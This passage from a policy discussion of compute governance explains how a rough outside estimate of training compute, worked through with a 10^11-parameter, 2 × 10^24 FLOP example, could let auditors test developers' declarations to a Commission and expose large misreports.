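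A presumed figure would be more useful for testing declarations than for replacing them. Developers' reports to the Commission should be accurate to within 30%, which is far more precise than outsiders can be, but a rough outside estimate can still expose a large lie. Suppose a developer declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 10^11 parameters. By the formula, the model can have trained on only about 3.3 trillion tokens. If similar models trained on 15 trillion, auditors would have grounds to ask for the job logs and the data. An honest developer could show them an unusually small dataset, while one that had used 15 trillion tokens would have to hide more than three quarters of its training.
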